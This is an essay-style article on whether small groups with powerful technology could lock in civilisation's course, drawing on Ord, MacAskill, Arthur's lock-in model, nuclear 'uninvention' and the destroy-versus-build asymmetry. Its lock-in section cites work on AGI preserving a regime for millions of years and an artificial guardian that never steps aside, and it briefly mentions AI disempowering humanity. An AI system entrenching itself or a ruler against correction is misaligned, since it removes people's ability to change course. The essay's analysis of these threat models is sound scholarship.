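# Whether a small group with powerful technology could make civilisation's course irreversible

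## What it means for a civilisation's course to be irreversible

Writers on the long-term future of humanity distinguish disasters from which a civilisation recovers from events that fix its course permanently. Human extinction is the clearest example of the second kind. Others are a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds and a world government that keeps power permanently. Some writers argue that as technology becomes more powerful, smaller groups can do enormous damage or seize enormous power, and everyone else may then be unable to reverse the result. They usually base this argument on the everyday observation that destroying something takes less time and skill than making it. Some compare this with the tendency in physics for order to give way to disorder.

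The steps are these:

1. Some technologies let a small group destroy, or take control of, what a whole civilisation built.
2. Destroying a working system is easier than building or restoring it.
3. Therefore the rest of the civilisation cannot undo what the group did.

Step 2 is the asymmetry claim, which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould put forward in a short essay.

The obvious reply is that people who want a civilisation to go on far outnumber those who would wreck or seize it, and have most of the money, laboratories and police. They may therefore be able to offset the few by preventing the harm, repairing it afterwards, or doing enough good elsewhere to outweigh it.

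How far this works depends partly on whether conflict favours attack or defence. Conditions are offence-dominant when attacking costs less than defending, and defence-dominant when the reverse is true. People often confuse these conditions with the asymmetry claim, which is a separate idea. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of nuclear weapons. They favour the defender even though they can't physically block an attack, because even a much stronger country will hold back from attacking one that can retaliate with them.

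Step 3 also does not follow from step 2, because rebuilding can be harder than destroying and still be possible. A fire can destroy in an hour a house that took a year to build, and the owners may rebuild it anyway. The argument needs another premise. In a scenario of destruction, it is that the damage goes beyond anything the survivors could repair, and in a scenario of lasting control, it is that the group stays in place and stops them from repairing it.

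### Destruction and lasting control

In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes (events that destroy humanity's long-term potential) by which outcome they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described the two outcomes that leave people alive. A catastrophe might ruin the environment so badly that the survivors live as foragers for ever, or a totalitarian regime might gain power over the whole globe and enslave its people, which Ord called "a world in chains".

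Extinction is the most clearly irreversible of these outcomes, though it may be the hardest to bring about. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. A process that could wreck the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to kill every survivor.

Human extinction would not necessarily end civilisation permanently. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth stays habitable. Even if intelligence never evolved here again, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. These are one philosopher's guesses, and he concedes that the most likely ways for intelligent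 life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's habitability.

It is fairly easy to imagine a war or a plague that brings down every state, but harder to show that the survivors of such a collapse could never rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit, as The New York Review of Books recounts, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. He guessed that most people would see the larger moral difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing the last one per cent destroys the whole future of humanity. His comparison assumes that the remaining one per cent, some 80 million people today, have a worthwhile future. If they could never recover, the moral difference between the two wars would be much smaller.

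It is hard to show that a civilisation will never recover, and Sienicki and Sienicki set a strict standard for the evidence. Let *F* be some harmful process, and let *Q* be the probability that, given *F*, civilisation keeps or eventually regains enough capacity for a viable future. The probability of irreversible collapse given *F* is then 1 − *Q*. A very low *Q* means that irreversible loss is likely, but not that it has happened. Failure to recover by some date does not show this either, because a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. Anyone who claims that a collapse is permanent has to explain what would keep the survivors from rebuilding, both ten years later and a thousand years later.

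The claim that control could be permanent needs a different argument again, because such control need not destroy anything. People might stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes, along with any realistic means of regaining it. The asymmetry claim, that systems are easier to destroy than to build, does little to support this conclusion and seems to count against it. A regime is also a system, with an army, a chain of command and usually a succession to manage, so if the claim is right, a regime ought to be hard to maintain and easy to bring down. Anyone who believes in permanent control has to explain why opponents could not destroy the regime in the way small groups can supposedly destroy everything else.

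### Three definitions of lock-in

The usual word for a course becoming fixed is lock-in, but its definitions conflict in important cases. Ord's wording, which MacAskill quotes, is the most intuitive: key aspects of a civilisation's future are locked in when they are "almost impossible to change".

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in by what an observer could predict. Their subject, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could preserve a regime and its goals for millions of years. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time, on their definition, if two things hold:

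- before that time there was notable uncertainty about how the feature would turn out;
- after it, a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability.

The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations similar to ours, while still treating things like the weather or the DNA of people not yet born as chance. Suppose this observer gives each of five forms of government a 20 per cent chance of prevailing in the long run. Then a coup succeeds, and one form rises to 96 per cent while the other four fall to 1 per cent each. The form of government is now locked in. Lock-in can also happen with nobody in charge. In one of the paper's examples, scattered groups send colonists into space in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently impossible.

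MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an effect qualifies if it could easily not have occurred, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. He also considered a simpler definition, in which a locked-in state is any state of society that very probably persists. The mathematical model for this would be an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. But it is hard to decide how much a society may vary before the state has ended. A loose standard would count a pleasant, changing society that happened to last thousands of years, while a strict one would exclude a society condemned to swing between boom and bust for ever. Either standard would also miss a case that matters to him. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the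 world after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its government might later change beyond recognition, but its initial dominance could still make a difference to the far future.

Suppose a ruler controls the whole world and could give up power at any time, but never will. Ord's wording leaves it unclear whether this world is locked in, because the answer depends on whose abilities count. Change is almost impossible for the subjects but easy for the ruler. One could stipulate that only the subjects count, but that is awkward when the ruler is something that other people designed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's definition because it is often difficult to say what options an entity has if its makers built it to disprefer certain changes. An artificial guardian that never wants to step aside might be unable to do so or merely unwilling, and the difference hardly matters to the people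 living under it. MacAskill objects on similar grounds, since he thinks rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases that "lock-in" should cover.

The two later definitions both cover this case, because they concern what will probably happen rather than what anyone is able to do. If the ruler will never change course, few outcomes remain likely, which is enough for lock-in. The seizure of power is also persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed and its effects are lasting and make the future predictably better or worse.

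The case is harder if the ruler may yet give up power or spend decades rethinking her values. MacAskill accepts that the range of possible futures could then remain open. He still classes the takeover as a persistently path-dependent event, partly because dictators tend to want to entrench themselves, that is, to become harder to displace. Under the other definition, lock-in might come only years later, once her choices had ruled out most futures.

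MacAskill regards lock-in as basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary between them. This seems right for most of the cases that worry people, but each can occur without the other. Suppose a good future worth 100 and an empty one worth 0 are equally likely, and some event raises the chance of the good one to 60 per cent. Expected value rises from 50 to 60, which may well be persistent path-dependence, but both futures are still possible, so nothing is locked in. Lock-in can also leave expected value unchanged, as when five constitutions would all be equally good and one of them is fixed for ever.

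Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by predictability. They admit that this does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society around somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. Both are predictable, but only the rash decision looks like a catastrophe, and seeing that requires a judgement about values.

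Lock-in also doesn't have to be eternal. The three authors count a lock-in of values if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is, even if an encounter with aliens ends it after a billion years. MacAskill states his forecast as a matter of degree. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. That is a large reduction for one century, but it would leave most of the variance in place.

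### Cannot, will not, and only at great cost

The word "irreversible" was ambiguous long before anyone applied it to civilisations. Lawyers and philosophers have debated its meaning mainly in relation to the environment and precautionary rules. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observed that because time flows, any loss is in a sense irreversible. That sense is too broad to be useful here, because it covers trivial losses as well as extinction. The philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asked whether each is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

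Claims of irreversibility can easily involve value judgements. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if something can be done but "it is not enough", and somebody has to decide what is enough. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the standard for civilisations is sufficient capacity for a viable human future, and recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technologies. By that standard, survivors who built a quite different but flourishing society would have reversed the collapse, even though the languages, libraries and people lost in it would stay lost.

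For the argument about small groups, the distinction that matters most is between three claims that all pass under the same word.

- **It cannot be reversed.** Nobody has the means, whatever they want and however long they take. Human extinction is like this for humans. To defend the claim one has to show some limit on what is possible.
- **It will not be reversed.** Somebody has the means and never uses them, as with the ruler who could step down. The defence here is a prediction about motives, plus a reason why nobody with better motives ever gets hold of the means.
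- **It can be reversed only at great cost.** The survivors of a collapse might rebuild over several centuries of hardship. Economists often use the word in this sense, and it goes with the idea of option value, the worth of keeping choices open while one learns more. Here one has to set the cost of recovery against the resources that people have left.

The asymmetry claim, that destroying is easier than rebuilding, bears most directly on how much effort rebuilding takes, and it could be true even if survivors rebuilt every time. Step 3 of the argument uses the word "cannot". To justify that word in a case of destruction, a defender must show that rebuilding would take more effort than any survivors could ever manage. In a case of control, the defender can fall back on "will not", at least for the ruler, but then the argument depends on whether the ruler can stay in power, and the relative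 ease of destruction hardly matters.

Experience cannot settle which of these claims is true of the worst cases. As Ord told Fitch, people usually learn by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe leaves no next time in which to apply the lesson. There is also no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so any probability has to come from indirect evidence and much conjecture. Partly for these reasons, it helps to separate feasibility from likelihood, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do when they argue mostly about what AGI would make possible and only briefly about whether anyone would want it. The three-step argument is also about what a small group could do, so it might be sound even if no group ever tried. A low chance of anyone trying would be a reason to worry less, but not an objection to any of the steps.

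## Taking back a technology and taking back the power it gave

The claim that a technology cannot be taken back may mean that people will keep using it, that someone will always know how to make it, or that whoever gained power through it will keep that power. These claims are separate because one of these can end while the others continue. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The distribution of power changed, but the number of bombs grew and the knowledge of how to make them spread. An army might also keep using rifles that nobody alive knows how to make.

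### How use becomes self-reinforcing

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Engineers improve a machine by watching how it performs in use, and users often benefit from one another directly. The economic history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines share it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

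A game with an urn shows how early luck can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A player draws one at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two thirds. After thousands of draws, each new ball barely changes the share of red balls. That share may have settled anywhere between almost none and almost all, and at the start every share is equally likely. Evening up the colours would take one extra ball after the first draw, but could take thousands after ten thousand draws.

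Both colours survive in the urn, but the economist W. Brian Arthur described a process in which one technology drives out the other. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) set out an early version of the model, and the best-known version is in his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive in random order, and each buys whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half of them are R-types, who initially prefer A, and half are S-types, who initially prefer B.

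To an R-type, A is worth *a* + *rn*<sub>A</sub> and B is worth *b* + *rn*<sub>B</sub>. Here *a* and *b* are their values with no earlier buyers, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are how many people have already bought each, and *r* is the value each earlier buyer adds. R-types therefore choose B over A once B's lead in buyers is greater than (*a* − *b*)/*r*. A similar rule holds for S-types.

Suppose that each type values its favourite at £9 more than the other technology, and that each buyer adds £2 to the value of whatever they buy. At first everybody buys their favourite, so each purchase is equally likely to move A's lead up or down by one. When A gets five ahead, its lead is worth £10, which outweighs the S-types' preference. Everybody then buys A from that point on, so a lead of five is an absorbing state. On average, one technology gets five ahead after 25 buyers. Each technology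 starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning, but if the first three buyers are all R-types, A's chance rises to 80 per cent. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

The cost of reversing the outcome grows with every sale. Just after A gets five ahead, an S-type is only £1 better off with A, so a £2 subsidy would bring that buyer back to B. A hundred buyers later, A's lead of 105 is worth £210, and the subsidy would have to be more than £201. Arthur concluded that small subsidies do nothing once one side has won, while a large one may drive out the winner instead of restoring a balance.

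Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first, so it tends to share the market with its rivals. The model also assumes that buyers choose one at a time and that nobody coordinates them. One of Arthur's examples is a country where cars have just arrived and drivers may pick either side of the road. Once enough drivers keep to one side, the rest have to follow, and a small payment wouldn't persuade any one of them to switch. But a government can move everybody at once, as Sweden did on 3 September 1967, when it switched all its traffic from the left to the right. Arthur's lock-in limits what people can change by acting separately, and much of it disappears if somebody can get them to act together.

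### The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of a bad technology that people are stuck with. Christopher Sholes arrived at the layout in 1873, after an alphabetical one made his machine's type bars jam. Remington manufactured it, employers bought it, and typists learned it. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that he claimed was faster. The economic historian Paul David argued in a 1985 article that the world had stayed with the worse keyboard because of accidents early in its history. His most striking evidence, which Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes, came from US Navy experiments that supposedly showed the extra speed of Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

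Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cited found Dvorak to be only about 2 to 6 per cent faster. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also treat the belief that QWERTY is inferior as a misconception, and think David's article did much to entrench it.

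Even a keyboard faster than QWERTY would not prove that the market had failed. According to the online essay *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, lock-in is harmful only if everyone would still be better off after paying to switch. If retraining costs a typist more than the extra speed is worth, as a press article reprinted by the Independent Institute argued, keeping QWERTY is efficient.

The critics seem to me to have the better of this argument on the evidence about keyboards.

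If Dvorak's layout is hardly better than QWERTY, few people ever had much reason to switch, so QWERTY's survival is little evidence of whether they could have. It does show that a standard can long outlast its original purpose, since the type bars disappeared decades ago. But a keyboard that persists because nobody much minds it is a poor model for a civilisation stuck on a course its people would give up a great deal to leave.

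### Collingridge's dilemma

People may realise too late that they want to change a technology. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Arthur's model gives one reason for this, illustrated by the subsidy that rose from £2 to more than £201. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct and keeping alternatives available.

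In his dilemma, late correction is difficult but not impossible. The dilemma also applies to harm that people can see building up, not to catastrophes that, as Ord observed, leave no next time.

### Three technologies that people gave up

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies had thousands of them. Guns helped a series of warlords unify the country, and the last, Tokugawa Ieyasu, founded a military government called the shogunate in 1603. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then largely abandoned firearms. In his account, the shogunate required gunmakers to have licences from 1607 and ordered fewer and fewer guns, while the warrior class went back to using swords.

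Historians dispute much of this. David Howell pointed out in a 2009 article on firearms in Tokugawa Japan that farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals. Regional lords kept guns in their armouries too. Japan was also at peace for most of the two centuries after a rebellion in 1637–38, so its armies had little use for any weapon. "Near-abandonment" is therefore too strong for guns in general, though it is fair to say Japan stopped fighting with them and fell far behind in making them.

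Two centuries of restraint ended after American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. The shogunate and the regional lords hurried to buy and cast modern weapons, and about fifteen years later both sides in the civil war of 1868–69 had modern rifles. The Tokugawa had kept the power that guns helped them win for most of the time that guns were in decline, and they lost it only after the country rearmed.

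South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had completed six when F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered their destruction. It dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told the public about them in March 1993. The people who had designed the bombs still knew how to build them, and South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium. White minority rule ended with the election of 1994, but disarmament did not cause this. Some observers suspect that de Klerk wanted to keep a future black government from having the bombs. If so, his government disarmed partly because it expected to lose power.

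The third case concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production. Rich countries ended nearly all of theirs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, although the methods for making CFCs are still public. The damage to the ozone layer is taking much longer to repair. In January 2023 a United Nations-backed assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

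### Whether the knowledge of a weapon can die out

In all three cases the knowledge survived, or people could import it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons could be lost. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and usually learn by working alongside someone who has it. Textbooks of nuclear physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge is lost if the people who have it die without training successors. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for about two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original invention.

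Part of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that the first plan, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. It had taken on some extra work, but its founders had also badly underestimated the practical problems of turning known physics into a working device.

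MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that computer models could not replace judgement. They said a new recruit took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and given up. The designers had a motive for saying this, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and their jobs depended on seeming hard to replace. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

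The record of countries that tried to copy the bomb is suggestive but harder to interpret. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in 1945. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. But these countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody can tell how long reproducing the design alone would have taken. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed, but was short of skilled people and had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 had also set it back.

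MacKenzie concedes three limits to the argument. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons are possible, which the first designers did not, and that knowledge would encourage anyone who tried again. Some of the necessary skills survive in other industries, especially civil nuclear power. And since past programmes mostly aimed at whole arsenals, nobody can rule out that a cruder weapon would need less skill. This last limit matters most for small groups, because they might want only one weapon. It is also why the paper treats both controlling nuclear material and persuading governments that they are safer without the weapons as indispensable.

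Uninvention in this sense would be partial. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows motion without preventing it. In a world with open borders and capable intelligence services, the delay might give others time to discover a new weapons programme and stop it. This protection would weaken if engineers built the missing skills into machines or software, since anyone can copy those.

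Knowledge could also fade while the weapons remain. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and former staff, many of whom worried that without nuclear tests their successors would lose the judgement to tell whether an ageing bomb still worked. The American laboratories have since spent heavily on simulation and experiments, partly to prevent this.

### What made reversal possible

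Giving up CFCs was much easier because chemical companies could offer substitutes. Households kept their refrigerators and hardly noticed the change. Japan and South Africa didn't need substitutes for their weapons because they had less need for them. The Tokugawa had no large wars to fight, and South Africa's fear of Soviet-backed forces in the region eased after a 1988 agreement that Cuban troops would leave Angola.

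These technologies were also easier to take back because few people had to agree. One company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and the South African government owned all of the country's nuclear bombs. The shogunate could supervise gunmaking because much of the trade was concentrated in a few towns. If anyone could have made these technologies at home, there would have been no small group to persuade or supervise.

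Outsiders could check two of the three reversals. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited South Africa's sites and went through its records. CFCs can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

Japan's restraint ended because of foreign rivals. The shogunate could control its own subjects but not the United States Navy, and restraint became dangerous once a stronger power arrived. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country gained little by refusing to join. South Africa did not face the problem, because it had no nuclear-armed neighbour to fear.

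Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means taking apart a system of materials, skills, institutions and ideas about what the weapons are for. By that standard South Africa's disarmament was incomplete, because the uranium and much of the expertise remained. It has lasted more than thirty years anyway, probably because no later government has seen much to gain by rebuilding the weapons.

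Those who already held power carried out all three reversals, and none of them lost it by doing so. De Klerk gave up weapons that his own government controlled, the shogunate restricted guns partly to protect its rule, and DuPont went on to sell replacements for CFCs. These cases are good evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology, but they offer little reassurance about a group that has used one to seize control. Such a group would decide for itself whether to give the technology up, and it might keep its power even if it did.

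## The claim that destroying is easier than building

Manufacturers damaged the ozone layer in a few decades, and over the Antarctic it will take most of a century to recover. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *The Great Asymmetry* (1998) that complex systems in general can only grow step by step, because each stage depends on the one before, but that a catastrophe can destroy them in a tiny fraction of the time.

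### Gould's essay

Gould's central example is the execution of the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. The revolutionary government of France guillotined him on 8 May 1794 because he had been a tax collector. His friend, the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, remarked that it had taken only an instant to remove Lavoisier's head, and that France might not see another like it for a century. Gould applied the same point to cities and species. Fire destroyed in a moment what Londoners had spent centuries building. Moas, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, took millions of years to evolve, and the last one died in a moment.

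He wrote the essay partly to defend science. He rejected both the view that science is evil by nature and the older view that it is good by nature but too weak to resist politics and superstition. He argued that science enlarges the effect of whatever people choose to do, and that the harm can be enormous because destruction is so quick. The guillotine was an example. In March 1792 the public executioner of Paris told the National Assembly that he couldn't keep up with his work because he owned only two swords and they needed sharpening so often, so the Assembly commissioned a machine.

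Gould suspected that Europe had 20 Hitlers a thousand years ago, each ruling a small group of people. With bows, battering rams and a few executioners, they could do only limited harm, whereas one such man can now organise the murder of millions within months. Gould thought average morality had probably improved since then, and that people perform 10,000 small kindnesses for every act of cruelty. On his view, the worst atrocities could get larger even as most people became more moral.

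The figure of 20 Hitlers is a guess, and they would differ from the real Hitler in more than their weapons, because he also had a modern state, with railways, a civil service and millions of soldiers. In the thirteenth century Mongol armies killed enormous numbers of people, mostly with bows and swords, because their rulers had organised them unusually well. Hitler's example shows how much can follow from one person's decision, but it is poor evidence that a small group could carry out the destruction without a state to help.

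Gould's comparisons also exaggerate the difference in time, because they compare the final blow with the whole history of what it destroyed. Hunters probably took a century or two to kill off the moa, which nobody could then bring back. Counting that whole period hardly changes the comparison, since moas took millions of years to evolve, but for London the choice of comparison matters a lot. The Great Fire of 1666 burned for about four days and destroyed more than 13,000 houses. Londoners rebuilt most of the City in roughly ten years, which is about 900 times as long as the fire lasted but far less than the centuries the City first took to build. They could rebuild this quickly because most of the inhabitants had survived and still knew how to build.

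### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a more detailed case in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) and several papers, as part of their argument that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives, if possible by biological means. Their *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015) starts from the claim that people can harm each other more easily than they can benefit each other by an equal amount, whereas Gould compared destroying something with building it. Their argument has five main premises.

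The most general argument for this claim is that anything complex needs many parts to work at once. Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), compare a person's life to a house of cards, which falls if someone takes away one card. Suppose a machine needs all of its 100 parts, and each part has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the year. The chance that the machine runs all year is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If each part has a spare and parts fail independently, the chance of losing both copies of a part is only 1 in 10,000, and the machine's chance of running all year rises to about 99 per cent. A house of cards has no spares, so applying the comparison to a civilisation assumes that it has none either.

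Persson and Savulescu also argue that people have far more chances to kill than to rescue. Anyone with a car could drive into a crowd on any day and kill many people. Most people never get the chance to save as many, because they would have to find that many people in danger and be able to remove the danger. The claim about killing is plausible, since a man driving a lorry killed 86 people in a few minutes in Nice in July 2016.

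*On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) takes as its next premise that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. This is doubtful as stated. The Haber–Bosch process turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and by common estimates nearly half of the world's population depends on food grown with it. But millions of farmers have to spread the fertiliser every season, whereas a few people could launch a nuclear arsenal in an afternoon. There seems to be no technology with which a few people could do that much good at once.

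In the same paper, Persson and Savulescu argue that accidents are more likely to harm than to help, because a system that works well can go wrong in more ways than it can improve. This is partly an answer to William MacAskill, who is hopeful about the future because people rarely do something bad just because it is bad. They reply that a terrible future could come about by mistake, or as a side effect of people favouring themselves and their families.

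Some accidents help. In 1928 a stray mould killed bacteria in one of Alexander Fleming's dishes, which led to penicillin. But Fleming had to notice it, and other scientists worked for years to turn it into a drug, whereas a reactor meltdown does harm without further work by anyone. Accidents can also ruin bombs and secret weapons programmes, because these too are complex and have many parts.

The last premise is that good things need upkeep but their loss does not. People have to keep providing such things as food, shelter and medicine to sustain a good life, while death is permanent without anyone's effort. Persson and Savulescu concede that removing something bad can also last without upkeep. They set this aside because they have in mind worlds so bad that ending all life would improve them, and their subject is a future worth having. But people can also remove bad things from a world worth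 having, as when they eradicate a disease.

### Rescues and vaccines

The philosopher John Harris found the claim "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu had pointed to Seung-Hui Cho, who shot 32 people dead at Virginia Tech in 2007, and had written that people can almost never save 32 lives so quickly. Harris answered in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that anyone who raises the alarm about a school fire may save more. He also described Flight 253, which was approaching Detroit with 290 people on board in December 2009 when a passenger tried to set off a bomb. Another passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on him. By Harris's count, Schuringa saved nine times as many people as Cho killed, in about the same time. However, the people on board survived partly because the bomb caught fire instead of exploding.

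Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied that such rescues are possible, and that people can carry them out only in rare circumstances. Similarly, they say that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective aid agencies, but only because the world is so unequal and other people built the agencies, so the donors cannot take all the credit. For a fair comparison, they suggest imagining a world with no laws or security measures to restrain killers, and with "harm agencies" that would kill people cheaply in return for donations.

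The argument that chances to rescue people are rare is right for one person on an ordinary day, who seldom meets anyone in danger. It applies less to a society, which employs firefighters, doctors and police so that somebody is usually in a position to help. It hardly applies when a small group attacks a civilisation, because people are already in danger. The outcome then depends on whether anyone can stop the attack in time.

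Killers also depend on other people's work. The driver in the example did not make the car or build the road, and terrorists who stole plutonium would depend on the government that had produced it. The imaginary harm agencies are meant to make the comparison even, but in the real world laws make killing harder and charities make saving lives easier, and both affect what a small group can do.

Harris also argued that if a madman could destroy the world with a doomsday machine, somebody could save the world just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescuer would do less good than the madman would have done harm. The madman would end worthwhile life on Earth for ever, while the rescuer could not guarantee that it continued, since another madman or an asteroid might destroy it the next day. They think ordinary rescues are similar. Killing a woman is enough to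 deprive her of her future, but she needs countless things besides being saved to have one.

This conflicts with Persson and Savulescu's own definition of benefiting people as making them better off than they would have been without the action. If a woman has fifty good years ahead of her, a killer would take those years from her, and a doctor who saved her from certain death would give her the same fifty. Likewise, preventing doomsday does as much good as causing it does harm, if the same number of years is at stake. They are right, however, that one rescue doesn't prevent the next attack, so defenders against a threat to everyone have to succeed every time.

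Vaccination challenges the claim more than Schuringa's courage does, because it doesn't depend on luck. Harris pointed out that giving polio vaccine to 32 children on sugar lumps takes about as long as Cho's shooting did. The vaccine took years of research, but semi-automatic handguns also took a long time to develop, appearing centuries after the first firearms. In 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases had saved 154 million lives in fifty years, or about six every minute.

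That total leaves out smallpox, which killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when it was still killing perhaps two million a year, the WHO began an intensified programme to eradicate it. The programme cost roughly $300 million, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If deaths had continued at two million a year, smallpox would have killed nearly 100 million more people by now. This estimate is rough, because the population has grown and ordinary vaccination would have prevented some of the deaths. Keeping smallpox eradicated takes little work beyond guarding the remaining stocks of the virus and watching for new cases.

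Persson and Savulescu answer that spreading smallpox would still be quicker and take less knowledge than preventing it. The WHO's eradication programme took ten years and had to reach every country. They think attackers who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill at least 300 million people much sooner. They add that English settlers infected American Indians and Aboriginal Australians just by handing out blankets, while protection required a vaccine.

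Stories of smallpox spread by blankets are weaker evidence for this claim than they seem. At Fort Pitt in 1763, the British gave away blankets from a smallpox hospital, but the disease was already in the region and nobody knows whether the blankets infected anyone. Historians still disagree about how smallpox reached Aboriginal Australians in 1789. Releasing modified smallpox at an airport would be fast, but the only known stocks of the virus are in two guarded laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and modifying it would take considerable expertise.

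Attackers could also choose a different disease. Persson and Savulescu gave the example of Ebola, whose only vaccine was then experimental and had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, and health workers now use it to contain outbreaks. But the general point still holds, because an attacker needs to find only one disease, out of many, that defenders have not prepared for.

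Elizabeth Fenton raised a different objection in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010). In an earlier paper, Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of winning a little. Fenton thought they had badly undervalued the prize. People who live with disease or failing crops could gain a great deal from science, and everyone might need it to survive dangers such as climate change. She may well be right, but science could be worth its risks even if harm is easier than benefit, so her objection does not count against the asymmetry claim, which she doesn't directly dispute.

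### What "easier" means

"Easier" could mean that destroying something is faster or cheaper than building it, needs less skill or fewer people, or can succeed in more ways. The examples support some of these meanings much better than others.

| Comparison | Faster? | Cheaper? | Less skill? | Fewer people? | More ways to succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executing Lavoisier or producing another such chemist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since the execution took a court and a government | Yes |
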